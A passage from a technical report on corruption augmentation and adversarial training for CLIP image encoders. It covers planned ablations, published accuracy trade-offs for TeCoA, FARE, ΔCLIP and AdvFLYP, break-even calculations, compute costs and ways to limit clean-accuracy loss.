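| Diversity | 100 million | A, B, C and D | Original | No |
| Captions | 100 million | A | Rewritten | No |
| Diversity and augmentation | 100 million | A, B, C and D | Original | Yes |

The caption run should use the same images as the baseline. Before training, researchers should inspect a random sample from each source and estimate how many images are noisy, blurred or heavily compressed. If source B has ten times as much blur as source A, the diversity run partly tests the effect of exposure to blur.

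The last run tests whether diverse data makes augmentation redundant. Write A₀ for the baseline's accuracy on damaged images, A_C for the run with added corruptions, A_D for the one with diverse data and A_DC for the one with both. The difference between augmentation's gain on diverse data and its gain on one source is

$$I=(A_{DC}-A_D)-(A_C-A_0)$$

Suppose these accuracies are 40% for the baseline, 46% with corruptions, 44% with diverse data and 48% with both. Augmentation then adds 6 points to the single source but only 4 to the diverse data, so I is −2. The gains overlap somewhat, but using both is still better than using either alone. If I were −6, augmentation would add nothing to the diverse data.

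The size run can express augmentation's gain as an equivalent amount of data. If each doubling of the number of unique images adds b points and augmentation adds G, augmentation is worth

$$m=2^{G/b}$$

times as many images. Suppose the run with 400 million images reaches 44%. Two doublings have added 4 points, so b is 2, and augmentation's 6 points are worth three doublings, or 800 million images. Li and colleagues' result corresponds to an m of about 2 for ordinary augmentation on clean images. The formula assumes that every doubling adds the same amount, so it becomes unreliable where the benefit of more images levels off, as it did beyond 400 million in their runs with small encoders.

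Each comparison should use at least two encoder sizes, because larger encoders gained more from extra images in Li and colleagues' experiments. A small encoder could make augmentation look better than additional data only because it can't make use of 400 million images. If the augmented run uses a consistency loss, it must encode extra views, so the baseline should train on enough additional samples to match that compute.

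All runs need the same zero-shot tests, without fine-tuning on ImageNet, on clean ImageNet, ImageNet-C with the held-out families described earlier, and a set of natural shifts. LAION-C would add distortions that are rare on the web, as long as nobody trains on them. The LAION-C paper includes the same condition, with an exception for analyses like its own fine-tuning test.

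## What it costs in clean accuracy and computing

How much corruption augmentation lowers clean accuracy depends on the size of the encoder, the share of training images that are corrupted, the amount of training data and the task. If most of the images a model receives in use are clean, a small drop in accuracy on them can outweigh a large gain on noisy or blurred ones.

### Why clean accuracy can fall

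With a fixed number of training samples, every corrupted image takes the place of a clean one. If the share of corrupted images is p and each doubling of clean samples adds b points of accuracy, replacing them costs

$$c=b\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

This assumes that the model learns nothing about clean images from corrupted ones. In Bolya and colleagues' experiments, doubling the samples and enlarging the batch added 1.1 points. With b = 1.1, corrupting a tenth of the images would lower clean accuracy by about 0.2 points, and corrupting half would lower it by 1.1. The real loss from this cause should be smaller, since the model still learns something about dogs from a slightly noisy photograph of one.

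An encoder has a limited number of parameters. If it trains only on clean photographs, it can use fine texture to tell two breeds of dog apart. Noise hides fine texture, so an encoder that also has to handle noisy photographs needs features for coarse shape as well. A small encoder may lose some texture features to make room for them.

A larger encoder wouldn't recover information that it is trained to discard. If a consistency loss works perfectly, a sharp photograph and its blurred copy have the same embedding, so any classifier that uses this embedding must give both the same answer. It will score 50% when separating equal numbers of sharp and blurred copies. An encoder trained to ignore changes of hue can't tell a ripe tomato from an unripe one by its colour, and one that gives a sharp sign the same embedding as an illegible one can't read the sign. These losses may not show up in ImageNet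 accuracy because few ImageNet classes depend on such details.

### When augmentation raises clean accuracy

Replacing clean images with corrupted ones reduces clean accuracy less when training repeats the images many times. UniCLIP's training on CC3M, for example, went through about 2.9 million image-text pairs 50 times. A model trained on the same photo of a dog with the same caption 50 times can lower its loss by memorising the fence behind the dog. Random changes to the image make this harder, so lowering the loss depends more on learning what dogs look like.

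Once the model matches a clean image to its caption almost perfectly, it also learns very little from another clean repeat, because the gradient is tiny. In the formula above, b is then close to zero, and it can be negative if further repeats make the model overfit.

This fits Li and colleagues' finding that ordinary augmentation helped over 30 epochs but not in a single pass. Noise and fog should also make memorising harder.

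### Adversarial training as a stress test

Random noise only occasionally changes an image in the way that harms a model most. Adversarial training searches for such changes and trains on them, so it should reveal losses in clean accuracy that milder methods leave hard to see. The usual search, called projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_k+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_xL(x_k)\big)$$

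The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The program moves every value by η in that direction, and Π_ε then limits the total change to the radius ε. At ε = 4/255, no pixel value moves by more than 4 of its 255 steps. This change does far more harm than Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which typically moves values by about 25 steps.

Corruption augmentation could reduce clean accuracy more than adversarial training does, because blur and fog can change pixel values by much more than 4 steps and can destroy information that an adversarial change leaves in place.

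TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder to match attacked ImageNet images to the descriptions of their classes. In FARE, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used no labels. With φ for the encoder in training, φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original and z for the attacked version of image x, FARE minimises

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\|^2$$

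FARE therefore uses a consistency loss with a frozen teacher, but replaces random corruption with an adversarial attack. Schlarmann and colleagues ran both methods for two epochs on ImageNet. This took only 0.02% as many image samples as CLIP's original training, but the ten attack steps per image raised the computation to about 0.2% of the original.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, used adversarial training during pretraining instead. They trained a text encoder on clean data and froze it, then trained the image encoder of their model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from DataComp-1B, with original and synthetic captions in equal numbers. This took three stages: 5.12 billion samples at 112 pixels, 512 million at 224 and 128 million at 336. The attack radius was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last.

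These are the zero-shot accuracies that they report on unattacked images:

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.5% | 70.8% | 68.9% | 62.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.8% | 46.5% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| TeCoA, radius 2/255 | 80.1% | 32.5% | 47.6% | 26.0% |
| FARE, radius 2/255 | 74.5% | 40.6% | 53.4% | 25.3% |
| TeCoA, radius 4/255 | 74.9% | 19.8% | 39.6% | 22.5% |
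| FARE, radius 4/255 | 70.8% | 23.7% | 43.9% | 18.2% |
| ΔCLIP ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | 74.8% | 46.1% | 63.3% | 37.8% |

ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong. TeCoA and FARE both started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and at the larger radius they lowered its accuracy on this set by 51 and 47 points, respectively. Accuracy on ImageNet itself is a poor guide to these losses. At the smaller radius, TeCoA gained almost 5 points on ImageNet because it had trained on that dataset's labels, but Schlarmann and colleagues found that its average accuracy across 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. FARE's fell to 67.0% at the same radius.

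ΔCLIP kept much more of its accuracy on clean images than the TeCoA and FARE models did, so pretraining on attacked images can still produce good results on clean ones. It was also more robust. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 60.0% on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for the better TeCoA model and 35.4% for the better FARE model.

ΔCLIP's clean scores are close to those of OpenAI's CLIP, but that comparison probably understates the accuracy lost to adversarial pretraining. ΔCLIP reached 74.8% on ImageNet, while OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels reached 76.6% with an encoder about half the size. ΔCLIP also had different training data, synthetic captions and an additional captioning loss. SigLIP 2's much smaller ViT-B/16 reached 79.1%, so a non-adversarial ViT-H/14 with ΔCLIP's data and recipe might have scored well above 74.8%. The results don't include such a model, so the size of the loss is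 unknown.

Differences in training data also make the ImageNet-A results hard to interpret. ΔCLIP's 46.1% is far below the 77.5% that OpenAI's model reached at 336 pixels, but almost level with OpenCLIP's 46.5%. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data tends to help on this set. The drops for TeCoA and FARE are easier to interpret because each model started from the encoder it is compared with.

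### Comparing encoders of the same size

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares encoders of the same size by putting them into LLaVA, a system that uses a language model to answer questions about images. TextVQA requires reading text in images, and the COCO column gives CIDEr scores for captions. None of the images were attacked.

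| Image encoder | Adversarial training | COCO | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | None | 121.3 | 42.9% |
| FARE, ViT-L/14 | Fine-tuning on ImageNet | 108.7 | 31.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP, ViT-L/14 | Pretraining on web pairs | 120.3 | 39.0% |
| AdvXLCLIP, ViT-H/14 | Pretraining on web pairs | 122.7 | 42.3% |
| AdvXL, ViT-H/14 | Web pairs, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 21.0% |

With a ViT-L/14 encoder, adversarial pretraining lowered scores by 1 CIDEr point and 3.9 points on TextVQA, while FARE lowered them by 12.6 and 11.9. Encoder size therefore doesn't explain why pretraining did better. But the models' original training data differed. Malik and colleagues also trained LLaVA around the adversarially pretrained encoders, whereas FARE's encoder is meant to replace CLIP's without retraining LLaVA, which may explain some of FARE's drop.

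The larger AdvXLCLIP encoder recovered most of the accuracy lost on TextVQA, as the capacity explanation predicts. This doesn't prove the explanation, because an ordinary ViT-H/14 might also have scored higher than an ordinary ViT-L/14.

The last two rows are more informative about fine-tuning, since AdvXL is the same model after additional adversarial training on ImageNet. That training halved its TextVQA score. Predicting ImageNet's labels doesn't require an encoder to keep its ability to read signs, though matching images with web captions sometimes does.

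Schlarmann and colleagues' LLaVA results also suggest that accuracy falls most on tasks that require reading small text. TeCoA at 4/255 lowered the TextVQA score from 37.1% to 20.7%, a relative loss of 44%. On VQAv2, which asks more general questions, the relative loss was only 15%. These results are a reason to test reading separately when using corruption augmentation, especially if the training includes strong blur.

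Losing sensitivity to detail can also help. According to *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), adversarially trained CLIP encoders beat ordinary ones at judging which of two images looks more like a third. An encoder that is insensitive to changes people barely notice has an advantage on this task.

### Fine-tuning on web image-text pairs

Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE lost so much accuracy because they overfitted to ImageNet, which is less varied than web data. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this idea in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes CLIP adversarially on one million web pairs from LAION-400M, keeping CLIP's contrastive loss and training only the image encoder. They compared it with methods that used ImageNet's 1.2 million images, with a ViT-B/32 and a radius of 1/255 for every method.

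| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 2.4% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.0% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 22.1% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 35.6% |
| AdvFLYP with regularisation | 55.8% | 38.4% |

These figures are averages over 14 datasets, and the last column covers three kinds of attack. Training on web pairs with a contrastive loss did better than TeCoA on both measures. FARE kept the most clean accuracy but was the least robust of the fine-tuned models.

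ImageNet's lack of variety explains only part of the clean loss. Regularised AdvFLYP's accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 29.7% to 13.3%, although it was never trained on ImageNet. PMG-AFT, a version of TeCoA that keeps predictions closer to the original CLIP's, was trained on ImageNet and did only slightly worse, at 12.3%.

Most of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training seems to come from the attacked images, not from fine-tuning itself. When Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP without attacks, average accuracy stayed at 62.1% with 100,000 web pairs and fell to 60.5% with 100,000 ImageNet images. Regularised adversarial training on 100,000 web pairs lowered it to 53.7%. The learning rates also differed, so the comparison isn't exact.

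Increasing the training data from 100,000 to one million web pairs raised the clean accuracy of regularised AdvFLYP by 2.2 points, to 55.8%. ΔCLIP was trained from scratch on billions of samples, and the amount of data may matter as much to its clean accuracy as starting from scratch.

### Adversarial training and common corruptions

The main experiments on ΔCLIP, FARE and AdvFLYP measure clean accuracy and robustness to attacks. They show how much adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy, but they don't include ImageNet-C, so we can't tell from them whether it helps with noise, blur or fog.

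Evidence from supervised classifiers is mixed on whether adversarial training improves robustness to corruptions. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C, while a variant that uses one perturbation for many images raised it slightly, to 22.2%. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) also cites adversarially trained ImageNet models that did no better on ImageNet-C than normally trained ones. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) reports weak results too, but cites evidence that the effect depends on the attack radius.

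In the earlier *Robust-LLaVA* tests, adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders did worse than the original on every corruption. A developer who is mainly worried about blurry photographs therefore has little reason to accept the loss of clean accuracy that comes with adversarial training.

### The break-even share of degraded images

Suppose a method lowers clean accuracy by c points and raises accuracy on degraded images by d. If degraded images make up a share s of those the model receives, overall accuracy changes by

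$$\Delta=s\,d-(1-s)\,c$$

This is positive when

$$s>\frac{c}{c+d}$$

For c = 1 and d = 6, the method pays when more than one image in seven is degraded, or about 14%. Here is the same calculation for some of the results described earlier:

| Training and test | Stage | c | d | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred text, tested on misleading text | CLIP pretraining | 0.3 | 10.1 | 3% |
| Gaussian noise, tested on other noise | Supervised | 1.7 | 28.6 | 6% |
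| Gaussian noise, tested outside the noise family | Supervised | 1.7 | 3.0 | 36% |
| Low resolution, MetaCLIP at 16 pixels | After CLIP pretraining | 1.5 | 6.8 | 18% |
| Low resolution, EVA-02-CLIP at 16 pixels | After CLIP pretraining | 0.6 | 3.2 | 16% |

The two rows for Gaussian noise come from the same network, so the break-even share depends heavily on which corruptions are in the images the model will be used on. Fog isn't in the table because noise training lowered accuracy on foggy images, so no share of them would make the method worthwhile.

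The break-even share also depends on how severe the damage is. ImageNet-C weights all five severities equally, but real images may mostly have mild damage. Suppose a method gains 10 points on severe damage and 1 point on mild damage, and a tenth of the degraded images are severe. The average gain on degraded images, d, is then 1.9 points. If the method loses 1 point on clean images (c = 1), it breaks even when 34% of all images are degraded, compared with 9% if all the damage were severe.

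Some mistakes are also worse than others. If a mistake on a degraded image does w times as much harm, the threshold becomes

$$s>\frac{c}{c+w\,d}$$

With c = 1, d = 6 and w = 3, it falls to about 5%. The same loss of clean accuracy could be acceptable in a camera that has to recognise pedestrians in fog but not in a photo library.

The share of attacked images at which a method breaks even with the original CLIP doesn't show which of two methods is better. In Xing and colleagues' results, regularised AdvFLYP beats CLIP if more than 15% of images are attacked. FARE has a lower threshold, 12%, but AdvFLYP overtakes it when the share reaches about 18%.

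### Computing costs

Corrupting images in place adds work to the data loader but no passes through the encoder. The loader usually runs on CPUs while the accelerators train the model, so training slows down only if the loader can't keep up. For example, if half of a batch of 32,768 images needs corruption and each image takes 5 milliseconds on one core, the batch needs about 82 seconds of extra CPU time. If a training step lasts 2 seconds, the loader needs about 41 more cores to keep up.

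Adding a full second view of each image roughly doubles the image encoder's computing. Total computing increases by less because the text encoder still runs only once. If the image encoder normally takes 80% of the computing, the total increases by about 80%. The second view also needs memory, which may require a smaller batch and leave the contrastive loss with fewer negatives.

The figures below are estimates of the image encoder's work per training sample, based on the assumption that the forward pass, the gradients for the image and its features, and the gradients for the weights each take about the same amount of computation. An attack step needs only the first two.

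| Method | Relative image-encoder work |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 1 |
| Corruption in place | 1 |
| Second view for one sixteenth of the batch | 1.06 |
| Second view for every image | 2 |
| Second view, with a separate teacher for the clean image | 2.33 |
| Adversarial training with two attack steps | 2.33 |
| Adversarial training with ten attack steps | 7.67 |

Duplicating one sixteenth of the batch, as the masked-view loss does, therefore adds consistency training with little extra computing. With a full second view, the same amount of computing covers only about half as many samples. By the earlier estimate of 1.1 points per doubling, consistency training would have to make up for about a point of lost accuracy.

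Training at low resolution can offset much of the extra compute. ΔCLIP processed 89% of its samples at 112 pixels, where a ViT-H/14 processes 64 patches per image instead of the 256 at 224 pixels. It used two attack steps at that stage, then three, then four. If compute is proportional to the number of patches, the attacks multiplied the compute for training the image encoder by about 2.7. The total is roughly what ordinary training on the same number of samples would require at 224 pixels. The full run took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

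None of these methods makes the finished encoder slower, unless it keeps an extra component such as DA-CLIP's controller.

### Ways to limit the clean loss

The simplest remedy is to corrupt fewer images. In the supervised blur experiments, blurring 10 to 20% of the images was enough, and the large gradients of degraded images suggest that CLIP-style pretraining might need even fewer.

Weaker corruption may also preserve more clean accuracy. The closest CLIP result comes from adversarial training. When Schlarmann and colleagues halved the attack radius used to train FARE to 2/255, its average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets rose from 61.1% to 67.0%, but its accuracy under attack at 4/255 fell from 32.4% to 20.5%.

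Another remedy is to keep the embeddings of clean images close to those of the original encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that this also preserves the similarity with any caption t. With φ(x) and φ₀(x) for the new and original image vectors before rescaling, and ψ(t) for the caption's vector,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_0(x),\psi(t))\big|\le\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|}{\|\phi_0(x)\|}$$

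If the original vector has length 10 and moves by 0.2, no similarity can change by more than 0.04. In the three-caption example, the clean image's similarity to its own caption was 0.10 higher than its similarity to the closest wrong one. Even if the first fell by 0.04 and the second rose by 0.04, the right caption would still score higher. If the vector moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.10 per caption, and the bound no longer guarantees that the right caption scores highest.

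Xing and colleagues used a similar idea in one of AdvFLYP's regularisation terms, which pulls the embedding of each attacked image towards both the model's embedding of the clean image and the original CLIP's embedding of the same attacked image. Used alone, this term raised clean accuracy from 54.3% to 57.5% and left accuracy under a strong attack at 35.0%. Pretraining from scratch has no original encoder to stay close to, but a developer could pretrain on clean images first and add corruptions later, much as SigLIP 2 adds its consistency losses after 80% of training.

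A developer could also finish training with a short phase on clean images. Xing and colleagues' control suggests using varied web pairs for this phase, because clean fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on ImageNet data but did not lower it on web pairs. That test started from ordinary CLIP, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on corrupted images would keep its robustness to noise or blur. A final phase long enough to restore all the clean accuracy might also remove that robustness.

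Weight averaging needs no further training. WiSE-FT, a method for fine-tuned CLIP models, mixes the original weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

The result is the original model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned one at α = 1. A developer can measure clean and degraded accuracy at several values of α and choose the value that works best for the expected share of degraded images. The averaged model is no larger or slower than the original.

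WiSE-FT was tested mainly on natural shifts such as sketches, so its effect on a noise-trained encoder needs a separate test. It also works best when both models share a starting point. Two encoders pretrained separately from random weights may use their parameters so differently that averaging them produces a useless model. For corruption augmentation, it would be safer to pretrain one model on clean images, continue training a copy with corruptions, and average the two models' weights.
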